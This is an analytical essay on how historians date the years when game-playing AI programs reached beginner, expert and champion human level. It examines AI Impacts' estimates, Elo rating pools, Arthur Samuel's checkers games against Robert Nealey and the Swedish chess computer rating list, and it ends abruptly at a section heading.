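# Dating when AI systems first reached amateur, expert and champion level

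## What a milestone date claims, and the estimates built on such dates

A milestone date in artificial intelligence is the year a computer system first performed a task as well as amateurs, experts or the best people in the world. Most of the older dates come from games, because games have fixed rules and clear winners, and strong players usually hold a rating or a title. Researchers subtract one milestone date from another to estimate how long machines took to cross the range of human skill in a task. Some then use that estimate to judge how fast AI might move from ordinary to outstanding ability in other kinds of work.

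Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an organisation that researches the future of AI, made an early argument of this kind in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She observed that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before they passed the world champion Garry Kasparov, and that backgammon programs needed about two. She reasoned that if narrow systems generally cross the human range slowly, general AI will also take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. But she saw ways this inference could fail. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess, where each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 rating points. By her very rough calculation, doubling the size of a human brain would add more like 300, so an AI that worked more like a brain might cross the range faster than the chess programs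 did.

That argument needs dates, and some of them have little evidence behind them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts beginner-level checkers (the American name for English draughts) at about 1956. That year Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, demonstrated his checkers program on television, and IBM's share price reportedly rose by fifteen points when the company showed the program to its shareholders. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't show how well the program played, but concludes that the price rise "weakly suggests" at least beginner level. Even that may be too strong, because investors could well have paid more for IBM shares just because a machine could play checkers at all, even if it lost to beginners.

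AI Impacts got the story through Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who wrote a book on computer checkers in 1997. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the passage, which dates the television demonstration to 24 February 1956 and says IBM's president, Thomas Watson, predicted the fifteen-point rise. An earlier obituary, *Arthur Samuel* (McCarthy and Feigenbaum, 1990), says Watson made the same prediction shortly before a demonstration, but it doesn't mention a date, television or shareholders. Neither version includes a game or an opponent from the demonstration. Schaeffer does write that the program could easily beat novices, which is much more direct evidence of its level than the share price. AI Impacts quotes that sentence in a footnote and bases its main text on the share price.

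A milestone date depends on the record of play at the early levels, the program's rating, the match result, the conditions of play, when the result was disclosed and how the level is defined. Any of these can be wrong independently of the others.

### Levels and dates

A level is a threshold of human skill in one task. Amateur level means the play of casual players, from recent learners to the average club player. Expert level means the play of strong tournament competitors or professionals. Champion level means the play of the best human, identified by either a title or the top rating. Dating when a system reached a level requires specifying which players or which rating mark the threshold. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) does so with a scale from Wikipedia on which a beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200,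 with Magnus Carlsen's 2882 of May 2014 as the highest rating any human had reached. Amateur level covers some 700 points on that scale, and a program could spend years within that range. AI Impacts uses "beginner level" for the bottom of the range and "superhuman" for play above champion level.

Other writers draw the thresholds differently. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses percentiles of skilled adults: the 50th for a competent system, the 90th for an expert and the 99th for a "virtuoso". It lists IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as virtuosos. But the 99th percentile is far below world champion level, since a hundred of every ten thousand skilled players reach it. A program could therefore become a virtuoso well before it could compete with the best players, and two historians who both wrote "top human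 level" might give different years for the same program because they used different thresholds. The phrase "skilled adults" also leaves open whether the comparison includes everyone who plays or only tournament players.

A third method defines each level by the scores of the people who took a test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places human groups and AI models on one scale of benchmark performance. Its average humans are mostly crowd workers, its skilled generalists have advanced education in another field, and its domain experts are specialists at PhD level. On technical and scientific benchmarks, it estimates that the best models passed the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. Most of the human groups have only two to four data points. The result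 also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. For their main analysis, the researchers removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. Most of the eight were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. When they were included, the average human ranked above the domain expert, so neither the order of the levels nor their dates made sense.

The achievement date for a defined level is the day a system performed at that level, whether or not anyone outside knew. The disclosure date is the day the result first became public, through an announcement, the press or a paper. Samuel's checkers program appeared on television on 24 February 1956, which is a disclosure date. AI Impacts says Samuel was working on checkers programs from around 1952, so a version that beat novices may have existed some years before the broadcast.

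Traversal time is the number of years between the dates assigned to a lower and a higher level of performance on the same task, so an error in either date affects it.

### The date bracket

Historians seldom know the date when AI first reached a given level. They rely on scattered tests, in which successes and failures do not carry equal weight. A convincing win against players at that level shows that AI had reached it by that day, and perhaps long before anyone tested it. A loss shows that AI had not yet reached the level only if the program was the best of its day, because a stronger one might have won.

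The date bracket is the interval between the last convincing failure at a level and the first convincing success. Poker gives a narrow one. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent compilation that follows AI Impacts' method, recounts two contests at no-limit Texas hold 'em between Carnegie Mellon University programs and professional players. In 2015 the program Claudico finished with fewer chips than the professionals, though the result was a statistical tie. In 2017 its successor Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin. The bracket for professional level in the two-player game is therefore 2015 to 2017, assuming that no better program existed in 2015 and that a statistical tie counts as a failure. Anyone who rejects the second assumption needs an earlier loss but will find few, because most poker programs before Claudico played the limit version of the game, a different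 and simpler task.

For the lower levels, the range of possible dates is often wide or has only one firm limit. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and judges that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. She has no record of a program failing against beginners in between, so the only firm early limit is the date of the first program, which leaves a range of 19 years. If programs reached the top level in 2017, they took between 30 and 49 years to get there from beginner level. Grace gives the lower figure, as "over 30", and quoting it without the "over" would present a minimum as an estimate.

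### Elo ratings

Where players have ratings, a historian can compare a program with people it never met. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In this formula, d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the average score per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Equal ratings give 50%. A 200-point advantage gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%, and a 400-point advantage gives about 91%.

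The formula predicts results from only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within its rating pool, the set of players whose games against one another determine the ratings. Comparing ratings from two pools requires a further argument that their scales match.

Programs now certainly play better chess than any human, but the year they began to do so is uncertain because their measured lead was small at first. AI Impacts ends its chess estimate in 2006 because in that year the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, while the highest human rating until then was Kasparov's 2851. If both ratings came from the same pool, that 51-point lead would give Rybka an expected 57% or so of the points against Kasparov at his peak, and only about 53%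 against Carlsen at his later peak of 2882. A modest error in either list would erase the lead and move the date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) converts a more recent program's rating advantage into an expected win rate of 98.8% against the strongest human player of all time, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 766 points under the Elo formula. (The formula gives an expected score, in which draws count for half, rather than a win rate.) No plausible error in a rating list would overturn that lead.

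### AI Impacts' estimates of 2020

In October 2020 AI Impacts published a series of short pages estimating how long AI took to cross the human range in single tasks. Grace was the primary author of the pages on checkers, chess and Go. Korzekwa (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, covers a real-time strategy game. The series also includes image classification and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Its overview, *Range of human performance*, is still marked as a stub. The table gives Grace's and Korzekwa's dates, the time AI took to go from beginner level to the top, and their reservations about the evidence.

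| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years between, as printed | The authors' reservations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | about 1956, before 1961 | 1994 | about 38, over 33 | Data mostly from Wikipedia, with several discrepancies between its accounts; "somewhat unreliable" |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | Early ratings from graphs whose sources Grace could not find |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | "Informed guesses" about early programs, which had no ratings; no thorough investigation |
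| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | An impression from private discussion with people who write StarCraft programs; "uncertain" |

Two of the figures do not match the text around them. From 1998 to 2018 is 20 years, but Korzekwa's table has 21, as does a wiki version of Korzekwa (2020) last updated in March 2021. The headline in AI Impacts' monthly index rounds the figure to "about twenty". According to the text on checkers, Samuel's program had certainly passed beginner level by 1962, when it beat a player of doubtful strength, but the table gives 1961 as the limit. A one-year difference hardly matters in a span of decades, but these slips show that the figures are working estimates and are not reliable to the nearest year.

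The top of each range matters more. All four pages label the range "beginner to superhuman", but they use very different tests for "superhuman". In checkers, the program Chinook took the title in 1994 when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws. AI Impacts concludes only that Chinook was nearly as good as the best player. For chess, AI Impacts used the rating list. It considered Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov but rejected it as the milestone, reasoning that winning a match does not establish a higher rating.

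For Go, though, a match win does mark the end. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017. Grace grants that this result does not make AlphaGo the better player overall, but in October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace argues that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would have won more than half. The Elo formula gives the same threshold, because a score of 89% corresponds to a lead of about 363 points and a score of 11% to an equal deficit, which would put the new version level with Ke Jie. Since the May version had just won its match against him, 11% is a very mild assumption. The argument's weak point is that the 363-point lead comes from games between two closely related programs and may not carry over in full to a human opponent.

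The test supports the label least well in StarCraft. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one strong professional, known as MaNa, who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa claims only that the program played at a broadly high professional level, which is expert level by the definitions above, so the word "superhuman" in his table goes further than his text. His two dates also come from different games, since the beginner-level programs of 1998 played the original StarCraft in its Brood War edition and AlphaStar played StarCraft II. Both dates in a traversal time must be for the same task, so the 20-year figure holds only if the two games are treated as similar enough to count as one.

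In chess, the choice of test can change the length of the crossing by nine years. The standard that Grace applied to Go would give an end date of 1997 and a crossing of 40 years, which agrees with the "about four decades" in her 2015 essay. The rating list gives 49 years. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a study of how programs might model human chess players, describes superhuman play as "definitively achieved by 2005", which would give 48. Part of any difference between the rows for chess and Go therefore comes from the tests used rather than from how fast the programs improved.

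At the low end of the skill range, the main problem is missing evidence. David Fotland, who wrote the successful Go program *The Many Faces of Go*, told Grace that data on early play are poor because the programs did not enter tournaments and so never earned ratings. Poker has a similar gap because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs. The compiler so had to date above-average play in limit hold 'em from a description of the 1997 program Loki as "better than average".

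For chess, AI Impacts had two graphs. One, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957, and the other, by L. Stephen Coles, shows one rated above 1000 in around 1950. Grace used Moravec's, partly because he seemed the more reliable source and partly because the later date makes the human range look narrower. That was the cautious choice for someone arguing that machines crossed the range slowly, since Coles's date would have made the crossing about 56 years instead of 49.

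## Informal matches and missing records at the lower levels

The amateur level is the hardest to put a date on, because few people had a reason to document it. Programs that lost to beginners played without the formal rules, spectators and published moves of a match against a world champion. Developers rarely entered these programs in human tournaments, where they would have earned ratings, and few people kept the games played in the laboratory. When such a program did win, people reporting the win seldom checked how strong its opponent was.

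Checkers has a better early record than most games, because Arthur Samuel published two long papers on his program and one complete game against a named opponent. Even he had no outside measure of its strength. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), conceded an "absence of absolute standards". He also described himself as not a very good player, so his own games against the program could tell him little once it had overtaken him. He measured progress instead by how well the program's preferences matched the moves that masters had chosen in published games:

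C = (L − H) / (L + H)

L counts the available moves that the program rated below the master's move, and H counts those that it rated as high or higher. A program that always preferred the master's move would score 1, and one that rated moves at random would score about 0. Samuel's older method of evaluating positions levelled off at 0.26 and his newer one at 0.48, meaning they rated the master's move above 63% and 74% of the alternatives, respectively. The newer method was clearly better by this measure, but inferring either method's level of play would require the same figure for human amateurs and experts.

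### The television demonstration and the Nealey games

Schaeffer places the program's easy wins over novices before the 1956 television demonstration, so it reached the bottom of amateur level by 1956 at the latest. Those wins don't establish that it could match the average club player. Samuel recalled that, with one of the learning methods he had published in 1959, the program played the middle of the game surprisingly well but did badly in openings and endings, where a club player could have exploited its mistakes.

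In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's leading players. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were editing *Computers and Thought*, the first anthology of AI research, and had asked Samuel for an appendix with the best game his program had played. According to a passage by Schaeffer that the University of Alberta reprints, Samuel decided to challenge a strong player and chose Nealey, a blind man from Stamford, Connecticut. The request is one reason for caution, because a program's level depends on how it usually plays, and its best game only shows how well it can play on a good day.

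IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". Schaeffer disputes both claims. Nealey first won the state title in 1966, four years after the game, and no recognised master had ever won that title. He didn't play in the U.S. championship or the other leading events, and he apparently earned his reputation by beating local players. Organised checkers ranked players as minor, major or master, and everyone except Nealey himself seems to have considered him a major.

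Because the moves survive, Schaeffer could check them in the 1990s with Chinook, his own much stronger program. In Chinook's analysis, the position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he took his last man off his back row and let Samuel's program get a king for free. Only one other move would have kept the draw. Chinook needed to search only 11 ply ahead (a ply is one move by one side) to find the forced loss. Samuel's program then made a mistake on its 25th move, which the published notes praised as a master stroke. The move weakened its back row and gave Nealey a way to get a king and draw. Schaeffer says that nobody had pointed this out in the literature before him. Nealey missed the draw and conceded two moves later.

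Nealey's comments at the time don't help much in judging the program. He wrote that it had played "a perfect ending without one misstep", but also that he had had several chances to draw. If any of these chances came after his losing move, the two statements can't both be true, because a player in a lost position can draw only if the opponent errs. He also wrote that the game followed published play up to move 16, except in a few places where he had tried to deviate. If the program took its opening moves from stored games, it had to find little more than eleven moves by itself, and one of the eleven gave up the win.

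A rematch the following year gave better evidence. Nealey and the program played six games over more than five months, with Nealey mailing his moves to IBM on postcards. The program averaged about a minute per move and Nealey about three. He won one game and drew the other five. Counting the 1962 game, each side had one win and five games were drawn, an even score that implies equal strength under the Elo formula. Seven games are too few to fix a rating, and two players who both follow published play will often draw whatever their strength. But on this evidence the program played about as well as Nealey by 1963, so an estimate of its level depends on how strong he was.

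Nealey was almost certainly better than the average club player, but whether he was an expert depends on the definition. If a future state champion counts as a strong tournament competitor, the program reached the lower edge of expert level by 1963. If expert level requires a recognised master, the games give no date for it and show only that the program had reached the top of amateur level.

### The games against masters

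According to Schaeffer, Walter Hellman of the United States defended the world championship against Derek Oldbury of England in 1966. IBM was a sponsor, on the condition that both men also play Samuel's program. Each played it four times, and the program lost all eight games "rather easily".

Samuel gave a different account in a footnote to his 1967 paper. He reported a 1965 match in which Hellman won four games by mail but only drew a fifth, played hurriedly across the board. He also reported two recent losses to K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion. He did not mention Oldbury in the footnote. Samuel may have left out a later set of eight losses, or both accounts may describe the same games, in which case either he or Schaeffer has the year and score wrong.

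By both accounts, the program was well short of champion level in the mid-1960s, and Samuel wrote that it was "still unable to outplay checker masters". But a loss is evidence only about the version that lost. Samuel used his older evaluation method against Hellman, the one that levelled off at 0.26, so those games don't directly test the better method he had by 1967. Hanson's wins are more useful here because he beat then-current versions. If expert level means the level of a master or regional champion, the last convincing failure in Samuel's record is from about 1967, and the date range for expert level starts then.

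### How the Nealey win grew

Later writers exaggerated Nealey's standing further. McCarthy and Feigenbaum's 1990 obituary, *Arthur Samuel*, calls him the Connecticut champion at the time of the game, "ranked number four in the nation". Feigenbaum was one of the two editors who had asked for the game, so even someone close to the event could get it wrong. The claim appears in almost the same words in the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Samuel* and *Arthur Lee Samuel*, and in the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, so the four accounts are not independent sources.

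Overstating Nealey's rank affects the dates. If he really had been fourth in the country, the 1962 game would suggest play not far below champion level only six years after the television broadcast. AI Impacts puts top-level play in 1994, 38 years after the broadcast.

Some writers also give the wrong year for the win. A lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *A Checkered History* lists the win over a "master" under the heading "Arthur Samuel, 1959", the year of his first paper. The win came three years later.

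In *The games that helped AI evolve*, IBM is more careful than it was in 1962. It calls Nealey a self-described "checkers master" and the program's later record against people "mixed". Even "mixed" is too favorable, since every later result that Schaeffer and Samuel report is a draw or a loss.

The win led the press to believe that computers had completely mastered checkers. Schaeffer collected examples, including Clark Whelton's statement in *Horizon* in February 1978 that computers "had long since been unbeatable" at such games. Two other writers made similar claims in 1979. A historian who relied on these magazines would put the end of the human range before 1978, at least sixteen years earlier than AI Impacts' date.

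In 1985, some people still believed that Samuel's program had been better than every human checkers player of its time, including the world champion. One person said so on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, in reply to *Why can't a machine be World's Checkers Champ?* (Trissel, 1985). Tom Truscott, who had helped write a later checkers program at Duke University, answered that this was widely believed but untrue, and that Samuel had not claimed it in either of his papers. Another reader, Jim Gillogly, put the program at the level of state champions, which fits its even score against Nealey.

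The false date may have discouraged work on checkers and so delayed the real milestone. According to the University of Alberta, researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years because of the impression that Samuel had solved it. In 1992, Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down his application for work on checkers. The man began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" This is Schaeffer's memory of one conversation, and the agency may have had other reasons.

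Truscott explained the neglect differently in Trissel's discussion. He thought few people would put in the work because they didn't regard checkers as an intellectual game. He also believed that if the effort behind any one of the top five chess programs had gone into checkers, it would have produced the strongest player in the world. He may have been too optimistic, but if he was even roughly right, the year in which a program reached the top depended partly on when somebody seriously tried, and the 38 years in AI Impacts' table include a long period in which hardly anyone did.

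### The Duke program

Contemporaries disagreed widely about how well Truscott's own program played. He wrote it with Eric Jensen and Bruce Wright, and he said none of them knew anything about checkers beyond the rules. In 1977 it won one game, drew two and lost two against Elbert Lowder, whom Truscott described as roughly the second-best player of the time. By the Elo formula, that 40% score would put the program only about 70 points behind Lowder, though five games leave a wide margin of error.

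Martin Gardner reported in *Scientific American* in January 1980 that the program's makers, Jensen and Truscott, regarded it as about the tenth-strongest player in the world. Alan Biermann, a Duke computer scientist who advised the students, believed it was "knocking at the door" of the world championship.

Leading figures in checkers disagreed. W. B. Grandjean wrote in the American Checker Federation's bulletin of August 1977 that several thousand "just average Class B players" could easily beat the Duke program or Samuel's. If he meant the grades used in chess, Class B is two steps below candidate master. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, replied in a letter that *Scientific American* printed in August 1980. Truscott later wrote that Tinsley had expressed "non-trivial contempt" for checkers programs, and he accepted that the gap between Tinsley and everyone else in 1979 was "just incredible".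 So even the tenth-strongest player in the world could have been far below champion level.

Gardner's report implies that the program was an expert by 1980 at the latest, while Grandjean's remark implies that it was an amateur, or at best a middling tournament player, in 1977. The makers had an obvious interest in a high ranking, and Grandjean was guessing at the results of games that his several thousand players had never played. The score against Lowder is better evidence than either opinion, and it supports expert level in 1977 if Lowder played in earnest and Truscott remembered the result correctly eight years later. Together with Samuel's losses to Hanson, it would date expert level to between about 1967 and 1977.

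Truscott's 1985 recollection that the Duke program "easily beat" Samuel's in a two-game match overstated the result. Samuel (1977), writing in the month of the match, reported in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* that the two teams played both games at once by telephone on 7 May and stopped when they ran out of time. The teams thought then that Duke had a possible win in each game. Later analysis suggested that one game might still end in a draw, and a bad early move by Samuel's program had marred the other. Samuel thought a rematch was in order.

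The match was also a poor test against Samuel's program of the 1960s, as he explained in a letter to Jensen three days later, which survives in the files of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1977). Damaged tables had kept him from running his latest version, so he had loaded an earlier one, with an earlier set of stored opening moves that was full of errors. Some of the errors dated from about 1954, when operators at IBM had punched the moves onto cards and copied losing moves along with the good ones. Samuel had also tuned this version to take five minutes per move on an older computer, but he cut that to about 22 seconds for the match. He still conceded that Jensen's program seemed to be better than his.

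According to Duke Magazine's *The Original AI at Duke*, Jensen and Truscott's checkers program became the basis for the 1977 version of DUCHESS, the Duke team's chess program, which competed in computer chess tournaments in North America, in Jerusalem and at world championships. Those tournaments produced placings and dates, but the evidence for the checkers program consists of a few informal games and some strong opinions.

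### Go before rated servers

Grace has no matches, even informal ones, on which to base her estimate for the early Go programs. Albert Zobrist wrote the 1968 program as part of a thesis on pattern recognition, and Grace does not know how well it played. For 1987, she relies on a graph from her earlier report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). The graph combines estimates by David Fotland with others from Sensei's Library, a wiki about Go.

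Fotland's warning about poor data applies to the years before programs played on KGS, an online Go server. A server that rates its players removes most of the problems that make the checkers record hard to use. Opponents have ratings, results count toward a program's rating even if no one finds them interesting, and a weak program can play hundreds of games without being invited to a tournament.

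The word "beginner" adds to the uncertainty. Go grades count down from 30 kyu for a beginner, then up through the amateur and professional dan grades. Amateur level covers many of these grades, so a graph of guesses can't reliably show when programs passed the newest players and when they reached the average club player.

### StarCraft's beginner date

StarCraft is a much younger game, but the evidence for when AI first reached beginner level is even thinner. Korzekwa has the impression that since the Brood War edition came out in 1998, it has been possible to write a program that beats someone who recently learned the game. His impression comes from private discussion with programmers, and he names no program, opponent or match that another researcher could check.

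Even if the programmers were right that somebody could have written such a program in 1998, that year would count as an achievement date only if somebody had written one and it had played at that level. StarCraft came with a computer opponent, but it could always see what the other player was doing, which the game normally hides. Korzekwa rightly sets it aside, because winning with that advantage is a different task. He has no detailed knowledge of early programs that played without it.

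The 1998 beginner date for StarCraft can only be too early, because the game did not exist before then. If the 2018 end date is right, programs crossed the human range in 20 years or less. The 1987 beginner date for Go can only be too late. Programs may have beaten beginners well before then, so the crossing took 30 years or more. Better evidence about when programs first beat beginners could therefore only widen the gap between the two games. The finding that programs crossed the human range faster in StarCraft than in Go is more reliable than either duration.

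### What researchers can still recover

Game scores are the most valuable records to look for, because a modern program can grade the moves even if nobody knows how strong the opponent was. Chinook's analysis of the Nealey game is the example to follow. An appendix to Samuel's note also records every move of both games in the Duke–Stanford match. Checkers suits this work particularly well because, as *How Checkers Was Solved* recounts, Schaeffer later solved the game, publishing the result in *Science* in July 2007. With enough old games, a researcher could count how often a program turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and compare the count with those for amateurs and experts from the same years. One or two games are too few, especially when the author chose them as his best.

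Running the old programs again is harder. By 1977 Samuel could no longer run the last version of his program, and he couldn't check its opening moves because he had given his checkers books away six or seven years before. Anyone rebuilding it would have to choose a version, a computer speed and a time limit for each move, and each choice would affect the level of play. Still, if copies of early Go programs survive, running them on a rated server for a few weeks would give better evidence than the guesses behind the 1987 date. For StarCraft, one early program with a known release date and a recorded win against a newcomer would be enough to replace Korzekwa's impression with an achievement date.

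The opponents' tournament records are easier to check. The year of Nealey's state title alone refutes IBM's description of him, and a search of tournament records could similarly show whether Lowder ranked second in 1977.

Newsletters from the time are useful because they were written before the stories became exaggerated. Samuel drafted his note for the newsletter of SIGART, a professional group for AI researchers, within days of the Duke–Stanford match, and Grandjean's remark appeared three months after the match. Samuel wrote that someone had asked the American Checker Federation for an authoritative evaluation of the two games. If the federation made one, it would show what strong players in 1977 thought of both programs, based on their actual moves. Grandjean's remark in the federation's bulletin that August may be part of its answer.

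## Ratings given to programs

Chess is better documented than checkers, largely because many chess programs had ratings. A program's rating can come from four different procedures. Some programs entered human tournaments and earned ratings as human players do. Others have ratings calculated from the results of a single event. Many commercial programs were rated almost entirely on games against other programs, on a scale matched to human ratings with a limited number of games. The ratings of the earliest programs are estimates by a developer or a later writer.

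*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 blog post, plots the federation ratings of Kasparov and Carlsen on the same graph as ratings from a pool of machines. It also includes a point for Deep Blue, which the author set "a bit arbitrarily" at 2900. A reader who takes a date from such a graph needs to know which kind of rating each point shows.

### Ratings earned against people

A chess federation uses the Elo formula to work out the score it expects from a player in each game. It adds these up over an event and compares the total with the player's actual score:

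R′ = R + K(S − s)

R is the old rating, R′ the new one, S the actual score and s the expected score. K determines how far a surprising result moves the rating. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the World Chess Federation (FIDE) makes K four times as large for young players and beginners as for anyone who has ever reached 2400. Suppose a program rated 1400 scores two points in four games against opponents rated 1600. Its expected score is 0.96, so it gains about 42 rating points if K is 40 and about 10 if K is 10.

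This method suits people, who usually improve gradually. A program can improve overnight when its programmer fixes a bug or moves it to a faster computer. If the program in the example suddenly played at a true strength of 1600, closing half of the 200-point gap in its rating would take about 13 games with K at 40, and about 51 games with K at 10. At four or five games per tournament, that could take months or years, and by then the programmer would probably have changed the program again. Official ratings therefore tend to show a program reaching a level later than it actually did.

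Several programs earned ratings this way. Mac Hack VI, written at MIT, played in human tournaments in 1967 and earned a U.S. rating within the amateur range, well above a beginner's 800. Northwestern University's programs followed in the 1970s. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Labs, became a U.S. master in 1983, and Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon, was getting grandmaster-level results by 1988. According to Regan, players informally call anyone rated above 2200 on the FIDE scale a master, while the international master title requires 2400 and the grandmaster title 2500.

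Prizes and bets set such levels before the results are known. The Fredkin Prize, which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin founded in 1980, offered $5,000 for the first program to become a master and $100,000 for the first to beat the world champion. An intermediate prize of $10,000 went to Deep Thought's makers. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. Regan treats Levy's FIDE rating of 2380 as the level a program needed to challenge him on equal terms.

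Even a threshold fixed in advance can represent different levels of skill in different rating pools. In about 1995 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) estimated that U.S. ratings were roughly 150 points above Swedish ones. If that was also true in 1983, a new U.S. master such as Belle would have been rated only about 2050 in Sweden and would have needed to improve considerably to become a master there.

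A rating for a single event is easier to get but much less stable. Regan defines a performance rating as the rating at which a player's expected score would equal the score they achieved. A program that scores four out of five against opponents averaging 1800 has a performance rating of about 2041. If it had lost one of the games it won, its rating would be 1870. If it had won all five, the formula would give no finite answer, and organisers would have to use a special rule. A developer who quotes the best of several events also selects for luck, as Samuel did when he chose his program's best game.

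### Estimates by writers and developers

AI Impacts' starting date for chess, 1957, is an estimate of uncertain origin. A graph in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) shows a machine at about 800 Elo in that year, while a graph in a 2002 *Dr. Dobb's* article by L. Stephen Coles shows one above 1000 in around 1950. AI Impacts found no source for either rating. Arpad Elo devised his system in about 1960, so somebody must have assigned both ratings retrospectively, either from surviving games or by guessing.

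Coles's point is especially hard to believe. AI Impacts thinks Moravec's machine was probably Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, which the Chess Programming Wiki calls the first complete chess program. *Historic trends in chess AI*, also from AI Impacts, mentions an earlier program that could play a full game, published by Alan Turing in 1951, but Turing developed it on paper. A program that a person has to carry out by hand could hardly play enough games to show a strength of 1000. Coles's graph also seems to place the present at around 1993, although it appeared in 2002. Grace was right to prefer Moravec's date, but the history of the programs is a better reason than either of the two she gave.

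Moravec's date is still weak evidence. Since it coincides with the first complete program, AI Impacts concludes that programs took about zero years to go from playing chess at all to playing it at beginner level. That conclusion depends entirely on rating Bernstein's program at 800, which is exactly the beginner threshold. If the program played at 600, it was below beginner level and a later program got there first. Rated games against people indicate that Mac Hack VI had passed the threshold by 1967. Programs therefore reached beginner level between 1957 and 1967, and took between 39 and 49 years to get from there to the end date of 2006, with AI Impacts' figure of 49 at the top of that range.

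Developers still estimate ratings for their own systems. AI laboratories report ratings for their language models in competitive programming, where contest sites rate human entrants on a scale much like Elo's. A laboratory usually gives its model the problems from past contests, works out where its score would have ranked among the human entrants, and converts that rank into a rating. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the laboratory allows. A model that solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A person who submits wrong programs before a correct one usually receives a penalty in points or time. The choice of contests also matters, since the training data may include solutions to older problems. Without the number of attempts and the dates of the contests, readers can't use such a rating to date when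 AI reached expert level in programming.

### How the Swedish list works

SSDF produced the best-known ratings for commercial chess programs. Its members tested the programs at home on their own or borrowed computers, using the time limit of serious human tournaments, two hours for 40 moves. They aimed for matches of 20 games and tried to give each program many different opponents, including old ones that its programmer was unlikely to have prepared for. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games.

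SSDF first uses Elo's formulas to calculate each program's rating from its score and the average rating of its opponents. Since only programs take part, this step gives their strength relative to one another. SSDF then sets the overall level of the list from several hundred games that programs had played against people in serious tournaments. Changing that level raises or lowers every program's rating by the same amount.

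More games between programs make the differences between their ratings more certain but don't make the anchor more accurate. SSDF gives a 95% margin with each rating, such as 2391 to 2494 for the program Genius 3.0 on a Pentium in 1995. That margin accounts for luck in the games but not for an error in the level of the whole list.

An error in a program's early rating can change the date of a milestone. SSDF rated the chess computer Mephisto Polgar at 2057 in 1989, after 94 games, with a margin of error of 57 points. After 1,693 games its rating was 1973, below the bottom of that range. Adding 150 points converts these ratings to the U.S. scale, where the first, 2207, would have made the Polgar a master and the later one, 2123, would have left it well short. SSDF attributes the fall to luck in the early games. The whole list also came down by about 70 points in 1989, which could explain most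 of the fall if the first rating came before that change.

That cut was one of many. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions between 1985 and 1989, totalling 180 points or slightly more, and another of 100 points in 2000. In Mally's (1990) *Interview mit dem Interviewer Göran Grottling über die Schwedische Rating-Liste*, Grottling, who started the list, gave two possible reasons for the early reductions. The list may have started too high in 1984, or chess players may have got used to playing computers, so that the same program scored worse against them than it had in 1984. In the second case, a program could reach expert level in one year and fall below it a few years later without any change in its code, and the date it reached that level would apply only to the opponents of its time.

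Grottling told Mally that some of the comparisons with people rested on only 9 or 15 games per program. If a third of the games are drawn, nine games give a 95% margin of error of roughly 185 points either way. Pooling results from 300 games would reduce the margin to about 32 points, but only if the human opponents had accurate ratings and were typical of the players on the scale. In 1990 Grottling complained that many players objected to computers in tournaments. By 1995 SSDF was finding it increasingly difficult to arrange meaningful games against people as the programs improved, so the link to human ratings was weakest near the top of the scale, where historians most need it.

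The cuts also make old ratings hard to interpret. The Mephisto Dallas had a rating of 1994 in SSDF's April 1990 list. *Historic trends in chess AI* gives it 1923 for 1987, using a Wikipedia table of year-end leaders that AI Impacts says it did not verify. SSDF lowered the list by almost 90 points between those dates, so the machine's published 1987 rating should have been higher than its 1990 rating. Somebody probably recalculated the older entries on a later scale. The difference affects when programs appear to have passed 2400, the international master threshold. SSDF rated Genius 3.0 at 2440 in 1995, but no program in the table exceeds 2400 until 1997.

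### Whether games between programs exaggerate differences

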